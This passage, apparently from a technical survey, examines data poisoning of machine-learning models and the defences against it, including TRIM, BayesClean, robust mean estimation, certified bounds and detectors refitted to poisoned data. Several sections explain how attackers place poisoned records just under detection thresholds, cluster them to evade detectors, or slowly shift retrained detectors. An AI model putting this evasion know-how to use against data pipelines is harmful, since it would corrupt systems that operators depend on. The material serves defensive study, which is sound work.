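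The measure of success was the test defence gain, the percentage by which a defence reduces the model's test error. If a defence lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.15, the gain is 25%. If it instead raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, the gain is −25%, and the defender would have done better to train on the poisoned data without the defence.

Without any defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage, as expected. But against the stealthiest attacks, at α = 0.1, most of the defences made the model worse. Even when the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection, some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and made the model worse at higher rates. Huber regression did poorly on every data set except the one on appliances. The pattern was similar for small neural networks, though the attack damaged them more than it damaged the linear models.

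The gains are negative partly because these defences assume poisoned records have large errors. When many poisoned records lie close to the clean data, they pull the fitted line towards themselves, and some clean records can end up further from it than the poisoned ones. TRIM then deletes clean records instead of poisoned ones. If 200 of 1,000 records are poisoned and the defender removes 400 clean ones, the poisoning rate rises from 20% to 33%.

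The other reason is that TRIM and SEVER need the defender to say in advance how many records to remove, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this at 40% throughout. At a poisoning rate of 10%, even a perfect filter with that setting would throw away 300 clean records out of every 1,000. A stealthy attack does little damage, so losing those clean records can easily do more harm than removing the poisoned ones does good. A defender who removed fewer records would probably have seen smaller losses at low poisoning rates, but a real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and could easily choose just as badly.

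TRIM also backfired against an attack on world models, the learned simulators that a robot's controller uses to predict the effects of its actions. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered up to 10% of the 5,000 records used to update each model, and weighted their objective to keep the changes close to the model's ordinary prediction error. On a walking task, a version of TRIM made the damage worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned records led the defense to remove clean ones, but they did not confirm this.

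In their experiments on an object-pushing task, a detector that adds up prediction errors over time gave an altered sequence a higher score than a clean one 86% of the time when the attacker put little weight on stealth. With a high weight, this fell to 51%, about chance. However, the stealthy attack lowered the average task score by 8%, while random changes to the same share of the records lowered it by 17%. On other tasks, the optimized attack lowered scores more than random changes did, and it cut the score of a running four-legged robot by 25%.

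### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a Bayesian linear regression. For each record, the regression gives a predicted label and a standard deviation that reflects both the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the line. The defender keeps records whose labels fall within a band around the prediction and removes the rest. This does not require the defender to guess the poisoning rate or hold trusted data.

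Poisoned records that don't fit the clean pattern raise the noise estimate, which widens the band, so BayesClean discards fewer clean records. In a synthetic test, TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of around 24%, even though it had the exact number of poisoned records. BayesClean was still filtering out the poison at 30%. On the real data sets, BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when the poisoning rate was above 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks, and roughly matched them at lower rates.

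In the experiments, BayesClean's band extended only half a standard deviation on either side of its centre. An interval of that size holds about 38% of normally distributed values, so BayesClean may also discard a lot of clean data. DUTI, a competing method that checks the training data against a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston house prices. The attacker in these tests did not know which defence was in place, so the results don't show how well BayesClean would work against an attack designed to evade it.

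### More records, each of them weaker

A record that looks normal has only a weak effect on the model, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs more of them to do the same damage. The formula for the slope gives how many more. The table shows different ways to raise the slope by 0.3 in the example with 100 clean records.

| Poisoned records | Poisoning rate | Distance of each from the clean line | Clean records at least that far away |
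|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30 | practically none |
| 10 | 9% | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 23% | 1.3 | 1 in 5 |
| 43 | 30% | 1.0 | 1 in 3 |

A threshold of 3 would catch all the poisoned records in the first two rows and none in the last two. But the fitted slope moves by 0.3, three times its standard error, in every row, no matter how many records the change is spread over. A defender who knew the true slope would have good reason to be suspicious in all four cases, but the method works because defenders usually don't know it.

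Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can often supply the extra records. Much industrial training data comes from sensors, and a plant tends to buy them from only a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one device can use it on many others with little extra effort. This is plausible for sensors but less so for data that people review or that comes from many independent sources, where each extra record means more work and another chance of discovery. The best results for stealthy attacks in regression come at poisoning rates of 20% or more, so these attacks are not small in the number of records they use.

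### When less conspicuous records do more harm

In the regression example, the attacker has to trade damage for stealth because the distance from the line both causes the damage and is what the detector measures. In other settings, the cause of the damage can differ from what the detector measures, and the attacker may not have to make that trade.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied a malware detector that its operator regularly retrains on newly collected files. They modified malicious programs to varying degrees by adding material from harmless ones, then put them into the training data with the label "benign". The smallest modification did the most harm, reducing the share of malware that the retrained detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0% at a poisoning rate of 2.85%. With larger modifications, at poisoning rates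 between 5.2% and 6.7%, the detector still caught at least 93%.

The harm came from the wrong labels, since the detector's performance stayed stable when Dolejš and colleagues labelled the same kinds of files correctly. A barely modified malicious file still looks like ordinary malware, so the label "benign" contradicts what the detector has learned from similar files. A heavily modified file looks more like harmless software, so the detector learns less about typical malware from the false label. In effect, the smallest modification came closest to plain label flipping, which also did well against the filter in Paudice and colleagues' experiments.

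The loss in detection is also less severe than it seems. Retraining raised the detector's threshold from 0.60 to 0.79, and the false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The detector's ability to rank malicious files above benign ones, measured over all thresholds, hardly changed. A defender could therefore probably recover much of the lost detection by lowering the threshold again, though this would also cause more false alarms.

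A small modification can still be conspicuous, and a filter that examined the structure of these files could readily spot the kind used in the most harmful attack. For the largest modifications, a combination of three filters stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files while keeping 84.5% of the clean data. Dolejš and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. It used 12,500 files and a single round of retraining, so it is better evidence that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its damage than that hiding an attack doesn't reduce its damage.

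Another exception arises when the detector does not measure the property that the attacker changes. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) ranks attacks by what information about the clean data is needed to detect them. The crudest attacks change the number of records, and subtler ones change how often each feature takes each value. The attack it proposes changes only the association between two features. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" in half of the records, independently of each other. An attacker could rearrange the values so that both are always "yes" in the same records, and each would still be "yes" half the time. A detector that checks features one at a time would miss this, however strong the false association was. A defender could also check pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and the attacker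 could pick any of them.

Some operators even prefer to train on unusual records. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) considers a malware detector whose operator retrains it on the files that differ most from earlier data, because those are most likely to show how malware is changing. Only the attacker's most unusual files then enter the training set, so a poisoned file that looked perfectly normal would have no effect.

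## Where the threshold is set and how much damage fits below it

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can place poisoned records where they do the most damage while still scoring below it. The possible damage depends partly on the threshold, but the number of features and the choice of anomaly score can matter much more.

### The threshold as a constraint

Koh and colleagues include this limit in the attacker's optimization problem by requiring every poisoned record to lie in the feasible set. The defender sets a separate threshold for each class, for example to discard the most unusual 5% of records in that class.

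Frederickson and colleagues found a sharp cutoff in an experiment with one poisoned record among 50 clean ones. They varied the attacker's distance limit from 0 to 10 and set the defender's threshold at 1, 3 or 5. The record stayed in the training set and had its full effect when the attacker's limit was below the threshold, but when the limit was above it, the detector removed the record and the attack had no effect.

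Frederickson and colleagues conclude that a very sensitive detector is best for the defender in this setting. But accuracy under attack was 94.1% with a threshold of 1 and 94.2% with a threshold of 3, so their results give little reason to prefer 1 to 3.

Attacks with many records also end up at the limit. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) let an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits place its records anywhere in the feasible set, and most of the records gathered around a single point on the boundary.

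### What a tighter threshold costs

Suppose clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the defender discards every value farther than a set threshold from 0. An attacker who controls 1% of the values puts all of them just inside the upper threshold to raise the mean. The table shows how far the mean of the remaining data moves and how much clean data the defender loses.

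| Threshold | Largest shift in the mean | Clean values discarded | Clean values discarded after a drift of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0.040σ | 0.006% | 0.14% |
| 3σ | 0.030σ | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 0.021σ | 4.6% | 16% |
| 1σ | 0.015σ | 32% | 52% |

Moving the threshold from 4σ to 3σ removes a quarter of the possible damage and discards almost no additional clean data. Moving it from 2σ to 1σ removes slightly more than a quarter of the remaining damage but discards another 27% of the clean data. Halving the threshold in that last step reduces the damage by less than half because discarding clean values raises the poisoning rate among those that remain.

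The lost values are also the hardest to replace. For example, a medical data set might include a small group of patients with a rare condition that raises a blood reading by 3σ on average. A threshold of 3σ would delete half of these patients, and a threshold of 2σ would delete 84%. A model trained on the remaining data would do badly on patients with the condition, even if nobody had attacked the data.

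The last column of the table shows what happens when clean data change after the defender has set the threshold. Frederickson and colleagues warn that a sensitive detector will treat any such drift as outliers, so the model can't adapt to it. The defender can refit the detector to recent data, but an attacker may have tampered with those too.

### When the attacker has to guess

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker is likely to know. Frederickson and colleagues think it very difficult or impossible in practice to learn exactly which defence is in use. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, because security experts consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy and a determined attacker can often work out the details.

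Keeping the threshold secret reduces the damage, because the attacker would rather give up a little of the contribution than risk losing all of it by overshooting. Suppose the attacker knows only that the threshold lies between 2σ and 4σ, with every value equally likely. A value at 3σ would pass half the time and contribute 1.5σ on average, while a value at 2σ would always pass and contribute 2σ, which is the most the attacker can expect. An attacker who knew the threshold would contribute 3σ on average, so secrecy cuts the expected damage by a third. If the range is 1σ to 5σ, the best choice is 2.5σ, and secrecy cuts the expected damage by nearly half.

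If the defender draws the threshold at random between 2σ and 4σ, the attacker can expect to do no more damage than under a fixed threshold of 2σ, and the defender discards only 0.85% of clean values on average instead of 4.6%. This works less well if the attacker can try repeatedly or see which records get through.

### Many values just under the limit

A pointwise rule, which judges each value separately, can miss an attack that is obvious in the data as a whole. Suppose a data set contains 10,000 values, and the defender flags any value more than 3σ from zero. An attacker replaces 100 of them, or 1%, with values at 2.9σ. The rule flags about 27 clean values and none of the attacker's. Meanwhile the mean of the data moves by

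100 × 2.9σ / 10,000 = 0.029σ

The mean of 10,000 clean values has a standard error of σ/√10,000, or 0.01σ, so the shift is 2.9 standard errors. A test on the mean with a 5% false positive rate would detect this attack about 83% of the time.

At the same poisoning rate, the attack moves the mean by 0.9 standard errors in a set of 1,000 values and by 29 in a set of a million. However, if the defender had to estimate the clean mean from 1,000 trusted values, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03σ, which is as large as the shift.

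The attack is even easier to see in a count of large values. About 26 of 10,000 clean values lie above 2.8σ, give or take 5, and the attacker has added 100 more. Higher criticism would easily detect this excess. To avoid detection, the attacker could spread the 100 values evenly between 0 and 2.9σ. The excess above any level would then stay below two standard deviations, but the mean would move only half as far, by 1.45 standard errors.

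### Ten thousand features

A distance filter becomes much weaker when records have many features. Suppose each record has 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A clean record's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squared values that average 1, so its distance is close to √10,000, or 100. Almost all clean records lie between 98 and 102 from the centre. The threshold has to be at least about 100, or the filter will discard most of the clean data.

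An attacker can use all of this distance in a single direction. Suppose 1% of the records have the value 1 in all 10,000 features. Each of these records lies 100 from the centre, so it passes the distance filter. It would also pass a check on individual features, because about a third of clean values are at least that far from zero. The mean of every feature rises by 0.01, so the overall mean shifts by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, about 34 times the shift in the one-dimensional example.

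In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use this attack to show why filtering by distance fails. With d features and a poisoning rate of e, the attack can move the mean by about e√d. They also point out that the defender does not have to find every altered record. Records placed at the same distance in random directions might be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects would largely cancel out. Only records that pull in roughly the same direction can move the mean far.

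Such coordination raises the variance in that direction. Along the line on which all features increase together, clean records have a variance of 1, while the altered ones all lie 100 from the centre. The overall variance is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² ≈ 100

so it has grown a hundredfold. A defender who looked at one feature at a time would see nothing, because the variance of each feature stays at almost exactly 1. But the defender can calculate the covariance matrix, which records how all the features vary together, and find its top eigenvector, the direction in which the data vary most.

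### A bound from the variance

A limit on the variance in every direction therefore limits how far the mean can move, whatever the number of features. To derive the bound, pick any direction and let a be the distance along it between the average altered record and the average clean one. The altered records then shift the mean by ea. If the clean records have variance 1 in this direction and the altered ones have variance t², the variance of the mixture is

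(1 − e) + et² + e(1 − e)a²

The attacker can keep this low by giving all the altered records the same position, so that t² is zero. If the defender rejects any data set whose variance exceeds 1 + λ in some direction, the attacker must keep

(1 − e) + e(1 − e)a² ≤ 1 + λ

Solving for a and multiplying by e gives

shift = ea ≤ √(e(λ + e)/(1 − e))

which is close to √(eλ) when e is small compared with λ. If the defender allows the variance to double, λ is 1. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the largest possible shift is then 0.10 instead of 1, and the altered records can lie only about 10 from the centre in their shared direction instead of 100.

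The variance check helps less when the attacker poisons very few records. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, records at a distance of 100 only double the variance, so the check adds nothing to the distance filter if the defender allows the variance to double. The shift is at most 0.01 with or without the check.

The defender can't set λ too low, because even clean data vary more in some directions than in others by chance. With n records and d features, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))². For 10,000 records with 10,000 features this is 4, so a limit of 2 would reject clean data. With the same number of features, the defender needs about 58,000 records to bring the largest variance down to 2, and over a million to bring it down to 1.2.

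The derivation also assumes that the attacker only adds records. Diakonikolas and Kane let the attacker inspect the whole data set, delete a share e of it and put anything in its place. Deleting the lowest 1% of normally distributed values raises the mean of the rest by 0.027 standard deviations, so the bound needs an extra term for deletions. Diakonikolas and Kane call clean data stable if deleting any share e of the records changes the mean and variance only slightly in every direction. They prove that, for stable data, the shift is at most a constant times the sum of this extra term and √(eλ).

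### Guarantees from robust statistics

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. For a single feature, the median already works well. If an attacker puts 1% of the values above all the others, the median of normal data moves by only 0.013σ, however far out those values are. That is less than half the 0.029σ shift that got past the 3σ rule.

No method can do better, even with unlimited data. Two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.025σ overlap in 99% of their probability. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can add to each distribution what it lacks relative to the other, so that both produce the same data. The defender can't tell which mean is true, and an estimate halfway between them is off by 0.013σ.

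With many features, taking the median of each one separately is as weak as the distance filter. Errors of 0.013 in each of 10,000 features combine to a Euclidean distance of 1.3. The Tukey median avoids this buildup because it in effect accounts for every direction in the data at once, but computing it exactly takes far too long when there are many features. Until 2016, the error of every fast method grew with the number of features.

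In the filtering method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the defender starts with the variance check, finding the direction with the largest variance. If the variance there is about what clean data would produce, the ordinary mean is accurate enough. Otherwise, the defender removes records that lie unusually far out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and then repeats the check. The method loses some clean records but ensures that it loses more altered ones.

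Looking along the right direction also helps the defender more than the variance limit alone suggests. A group of records 10 standard deviations out in one direction only doubles the variance, but the records stand out clearly once the defender looks in that direction. To stay hidden, the attacker must keep them within about 3 standard deviations, where clean records also occur. This reduces the shift to about 0.03, roughly the same as in the one-dimensional example.

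The guaranteed error depends on what the defender can assume about clean data. The table leaves out constant factors, so its last column shows only the error's rough size.

| Assumption about clean data | Smallest error any method can guarantee | At a poisoning rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with variance 1 in every direction | e | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, variance 1 | e√ln(1/e) | 0.02 |
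| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √e | 0.1 |

None of these errors depends on the number of features, d, but the amount of data needed does. If e is the poisoning rate, the guarantee in the second row requires on the order of d/e² records, or about 100 million with 10,000 features and a poisoning rate of 1%. The guarantee in the third row requires on the order of d/e records, ignoring a logarithmic factor, or about a million in the same case.

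Real data rarely have the same variance in every direction. A defender who knows the clean covariance can equalize the variance with a linear transformation. But if the defender has to estimate the covariance from the suspect data, an attacker can hide malicious points in directions where the defender wrongly expects a lot of variation.

The first fast algorithms tolerated only a very small share of altered records and needed more data than most users could store. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) improved on both. In its experiments, earlier methods' error grew with the number of features, while its filter's error was almost the same as the sampling error in clean data.

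### Certified bounds for trained models

For a classifier, the defender cares about test error rather than the mean of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how to put an upper limit on the damage from any attack that passes a fixed filter.

Take any model θ, and let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean data and W(θ) its loss on the worst record in the feasible set. The attacker adds poisoned records equal to a share e of the clean ones. The total loss of θ, per clean record, is then at most L(θ) + eW(θ). Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than that. Since no record has a negative loss, its loss on the clean records alone can't be higher either:

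clean loss of the trained model ≤ L(θ) + e × W(θ)

If some model has a loss of 0.02 on the clean data and 0.2 on the worst record that could pass the filter, for example, then poisoned records equal to 30% of the clean data can't push the trained model's clean loss above 0.08. Every model θ gives a bound like this, so the defender searches for the one that gives the lowest. For the classifiers in the study, the loss is never smaller than the error rate, so a limit on the loss also limits the error rate.

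Steinhardt and colleagues studied a filter that discards records too far from the centre of their class, measured both by ordinary distance and along the line between the two class centres. When the attacker added poisoned records equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified a test error of at most 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and at most 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. The strongest attack they found reached a test error of 4%.

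The same filter protected a classifier of film reviews much less. Poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data raised its test error from 12% to 23%. Each review has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of them are of little use in predicting whether the review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues think these irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart, much as the extra features in the earlier example gave the attacker more distance to use.

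The certificates depend on two main assumptions: the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and the filter doesn't remove clean records that matter to the model. The second may not hold at Steinhardt and colleagues' example thresholds, which discard 30% of the data. The proof also requires a convex loss, so that training can't get stuck in a poor solution, which rules out most neural networks.

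The filter in these experiments also knew the true class centres. A filter that estimates them from poisoned data can be much weaker. Even with a fixed filter, the defender needs the clean data to calculate the bound, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it for comparing defences at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a system in use.

More recent methods extend certification to neural networks, and usually replace the filter with a limit on how many records the attacker changes and by how much. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives upper bounds on the success of any such attack on a model trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. At each training step, it computes a range that contains all the parameters the attacker could have produced. The range also includes some parameters that no attack could reach, and this excess can build up over the steps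 until the bound is useless.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this slack by writing the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimization problem. The solution gives both the worst possible attack and the tightest possible certificate. The older methods could not certify any accuracy above 0% on the paper's data sets, because these were smaller than the ones in earlier studies.

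The exact method is so slow that it works only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested linear models on at most 320 training records. On a set of 100, they could prove within an hour that an attack was the worst possible only if it flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more, the method still gave a valid bound, but not necessarily the tightest one. The results also hold only for one random starting point and one order of the training data.

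### When nobody knows the poisoning rate

All these bounds depend on the poisoning rate, which a defender usually doesn't know. At a rate of one half, robust estimation becomes impossible, because the attacker can supply a second data set with a different mean and the defender can't tell which is genuine. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) works out the best possible accuracy for rates up to this limit, whereas much of the earlier work covered only rates a fixed distance below it.

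When less than half the data is altered, the defender can often get a good estimate without knowing the share. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, observe that most robust methods reach their best accuracy only when the user supplies a tight upper limit on that share. They give a general procedure that makes any such method work essentially as well without the limit.

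Some methods hardly need the correction. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) altered 20% of the data and varied the rate each method assumed from 1% to 46%. Most methods had nearly the same error at every assumed rate. One method, based on gradient descent, became less accurate when the assumed rate was too low.

It is harder to say how accurate the estimate is. A 95% confidence interval has to contain the true mean 95% of the time, whatever the attacker does. If the defender knows the rate, they can work out the largest likely error and make the interval that wide. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) notes that this doesn't work when the rate is unknown, because the largest likely error depends on the rate.

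Suppose the data look exactly like a clean normal sample with mean 0. The true mean could still be slightly above 0 if an attacker added enough low values to hide the difference. The two possibilities differ mainly at the upper extreme, where a higher mean would produce more very large values than the data contain. Such values are rare in any sample, so the defender needs an enormous amount of data to rule out the attack.

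*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) showed that a confidence interval for a single feature must be exponentially wider to be valid when the poisoning rate is unknown. If the rate is known to be zero, halving the interval's width takes four times as many records. If the rate is unknown, the number of records must be raised to roughly the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶ for example, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

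*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to any number of features. It also shows that a broad class of fast algorithms can't match the best possible confidence region, which takes too long to compute. The paper's algorithm comes as close as that class allows, but the number of records it needs is a power of the number of features, and halving the size of the region roughly quadruples the exponent.

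The task is easier against a weaker attacker, but still harder than when the poisoning rate is known. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) considers an attacker who can shift the true value behind some measurements but can't see or control the random noise in them. If the defender knows neither the poisoning rate nor the size of the noise, the confidence interval's width shrinks no faster than the eighth root of the number of records grows, so halving it takes at least 256 times as much data.

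Diakonikolas and colleagues still assume that the defender knows an upper limit on the poisoning rate, which they set at 5%. The defender has to get that limit from outside the data, for example from knowing how many suppliers contributed records and how many an attacker could plausibly control.

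## When the detector is fitted to the poisoned data

The certified bounds for classifiers assume a filter that is given the centre of each clean class in advance. Many defenders instead have to learn what a normal record looks like from the data they have collected, which may include records an attacker has altered. The attacker can then influence the detector as well as the model it protects.

### Masking and swamping

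Masking occurs when poisoned records distort the detector's model of normal data so much that they hide one another. Swamping occurs when the distortion makes clean records look unusual, so the detector flags them instead.

Suppose a data set has 100 clean values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The defender calculates the mean and standard deviation from the data and flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. A single poisoned value at 10 raises the standard deviation to 1.4 but still lies seven standard deviations from the mean, so it is flagged. If the attacker instead adds 12 values at 10, the mean rises to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 3.2. The poisoned values are then only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, and none are flagged.

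Placing them further out would not expose them, because the standard deviation would grow too. When poisoned values at a single point make up a share e of the data, their distance from the mean is always less than

√((1 − e)/e) standard deviations

This limit is 3 when e is 10%, so at that share or above, the rule can't flag the poisoned points at any distance. This is easy to fix when there is only one feature. A defender who measured each point's distance from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median, would catch all 12.

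A nearest-neighbour detector can suffer from masking and swamping at the same time. Suppose a class contains 1,000 clean records and 30 poisoned ones that all sit at the same point. If the detector scores each record by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, every poisoned record scores zero. A defender who discards the highest-scoring 5% loses 51 clean records and no poisoned ones, and the poisoning rate rises from 2.9% to 3.1%.

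### Five detectors against 3% poison

Koh and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do when the defender fits the detector to clean and poisoned data together. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to at most 3% of the clean ones. The defender then used the detector to discard the most unusual 5% of each class and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary.

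Three of the five detectors they used were the class-centre, nearest-neighbour and training-loss detectors described earlier. The "slab" detector measures distance from the class centre only along the line that joins the two centres. The SVD (singular value decomposition) detector finds a limited set of directions that account for most of the data and gives high scores to records that lie far outside them.

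The attacker did not know which detector the defender would use, so an attack had to get past all five. The table gives the test error under whichever detector limited the damage most.

| Data | Features | Test error, clean data | Test error, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
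| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 1% | little change |

On the Enron data, 3% is about 124 emails, and the defender discarded more emails than the attacker had added. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the detectors.

The attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. But Koh and colleagues did not consider attacks that deliberately cause swamping by getting the detector to throw out especially useful clean records. Such attacks might do more damage.

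### Tight clusters and stable detectors

A few records can strongly affect some of these detectors, and a tight cluster gets past them. The nearest-neighbour detector is the obvious case. The loss detector is another, because a model that fits one member of a cluster fits all of them, so fitting the cluster lowers the total training loss more than fitting a single stray record does.

A cluster can also evade the SVD detector by adding its own direction to those the detector treats as normal. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a robust filter would find the altered records from the direction they share, but the SVD detector would treat that direction as the most typical in the data and score the records close to zero.

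The class-centre and slab detectors are more stable. A small share of poisoned records can't move a class average far, and any single record distant enough to do so would exceed the threshold. Clustering doesn't help here, so the attacker has to search for the most damaging records that pass. This is a constrained optimization problem whose constraints depend on the poisoned records. Koh and colleagues handle this by optimizing the records against a fixed detector, refitting the detector to the result, and repeating.

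Refitting the detector hardly mattered on the Enron emails at 3% poison, where an attack that used limits calculated once from the clean data did only a few percentage points less damage. It mattered much more on the handwritten digits when the attacker added 30%. The attack raised the test error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 with it, probably because refitting let the added records rotate the line between the class centres that the slab detector relies on.

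The stable detectors also did the most to limit the damage. Without the class-centre detector, the attacker could have placed records arbitrarily far away. Removing the nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors would have left the attacks just as effective.

### Choosing the model that judges the records

The loss detector is the most circular of the five, since it scores the poisoned records with a model that those records helped to train. Koh and colleagues exploit this in two of their three attacks. They first choose a bad model that they want the defender to learn. It must make many errors on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise training would produce a different model. They then look for records that fit the bad model well and pull training towards it. If the attack succeeds, the loss detector's model is close to the bad one, so the poisoned records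 look normal.

This step made a large difference on the Enron data. Against the loss detector, an older attack that skipped it raised test error to only 10%, even with some of the other improvements added, while the new version raised it to 24%.

But the attacker has to predict the defender's model quite accurately. When the defender trained for only one pass over the data, or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss detector significantly reduced the damage from all three attacks. The other four detectors did not benefit in the same way. Keeping the training procedure secret may therefore help the defender, but only if the detector depends on the trained model.

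### Two points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for some models, putting all the poisoned records in a few places doesn't weaken an attack. An attacker who can produce a given model with some number of poisoned records can produce the same model with at most that many, placed at two distinct points, one in each class.

The proof starts from the condition that training satisfies when it finishes. Each record pushes the model's parameters in some direction (the gradient of its loss), and at the trained model θ all the pushes cancel:

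λθ + sum of clean pushes + sum of poisoned pushes = 0

λθ comes from regularization, which penalizes large parameters. The total loss has a single minimum, so any set of poisoned records with the same total push leads to the same model.

In an SVM, a record with features x and label y (+1 or −1) adds −yx to the gradient of the loss if the model fits it badly, and nothing otherwise. Three badly fitted records with the label +1, at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), add a total of −(6, 6). Three copies of their average, (2, 2), add the same total. The average of badly fitted records in one class is also badly fitted, and it passes the detector if the feasible set for that class is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. The attacker can merge the records in the other class in the same way, leaving two distinct points.

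For logistic regression, another common linear classifier, the merged point must be a weighted average of the records, because records that the model fits worse have more influence on training. Koh and colleagues show that replacing the records never requires more copies of the merged point than there were records.

The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes. For an SVM with k classes, the proof gives k(k − 1) points, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits. The number of copies may be a fraction, so a real attack can only approximate it.

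The theorem assumes the feasible set stays fixed, but a detector fitted to the poisoned data changes when the attacker merges records. Koh and colleagues expect this change to help the attacker, since detectors tend to accept clusters, but they do not prove it. In the three-record example, the class centre does not move, because the merged records have the same average as the originals. The distance threshold could still move slightly, because it depends on how far all the records lie from the centre.

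Such an attack is sparse in that it uses few distinct locations, but it does not have to be small in any other sense. For example, all 124 poisoned emails could sit at two points near the edge of the feasible set, far from most clean emails.

A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy without breaking up the cluster. A nearest-neighbour detector could instead measure the distance to the 125th-nearest record, which would lie outside a cluster of 124 poisoned emails. But the detector would also give high scores to any isolated group of fewer than 125 genuine emails, such as messages in a rarely used language.

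### Detectors that keep learning

So far we have assumed that the defender fits the detector once. If the defender retrains it regularly, an attacker can use each round of retraining to make the next step of the attack look normal.

Rubinstein and colleagues studied this problem in *Antidote* (2009), using a detector for unusual traffic volumes on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions. Like the SVD detector, their detector learns the directions in which normal data vary. An attacker who plans to flood a particular route can send extra traffic along it beforehand, so that the detector learns to expect large variations there. In "boiling frog" poisoning, the slow version of this attack, the attacker increases the extra traffic slightly with each round of retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a detector from robust statistics, and poisoning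 affected it much less.

To see how far such an attack can go, suppose a detector flags any value more than 3 from its current centre, c. Clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each value that passes moves c slightly towards it, and flagged values have no effect. The attacker always sends values just below the upper limit of c + 3.

The centre moves upwards at first. As it rises, the clean values lie further below it on average and pull it down harder, until they balance the upward pull of the poisoned values.

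| Attacker's share of the values | Where the centre settles | Largest value that passes | Clean values flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 3.35 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7% |
| 35% | never | no limit | nearly all, eventually |

When poisoned values make up more than about a third of the data, the detector wrongly flags so many of the lower clean values (swamping) that the rest can't stop the centre from shifting towards the poisoned values. As the centre shifts, fewer clean values pass, until the detector is fitted only to the attacker's data.

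The defender can also use the last column to stop the attack. If the operator halts retraining whenever the detector flags more than 1% of clean values, the centre can't move beyond about 0.67, whatever share of the data the attacker controls, so no value above about 3.7 can pass.

Kloft and Laskov proved limits of this kind for detectors based on a moving centre, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). An attacker with full control of the incoming data can eventually move the centre as far as they like. If the attacker controls only part of the data and the operator caps the false positive rate, the attacker's progress has a strict upper bound.

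Even when the attacker has full control, how fast the centre moves depends on how the detector weights old data. If the centre in the example is the average of all n values accepted so far, the attacker needs about 1.7n more values to move it by 3 and 6.4n to move it by 6. If each new value instead has a fixed weight of 1/n, moving the centre by 3 takes only about n values, and moving it by 6 takes about 2n. A detector that gives old data less weight over time adapts faster to both real changes and false ones.

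A cap on false alarms requires someone to check which alarms are false, and a genuine change in the data can push false alarms over the cap, as an attack can. The operator then has to decide whether to resume retraining, just when the detector is most out of date.

### Where gradual poisoning failed

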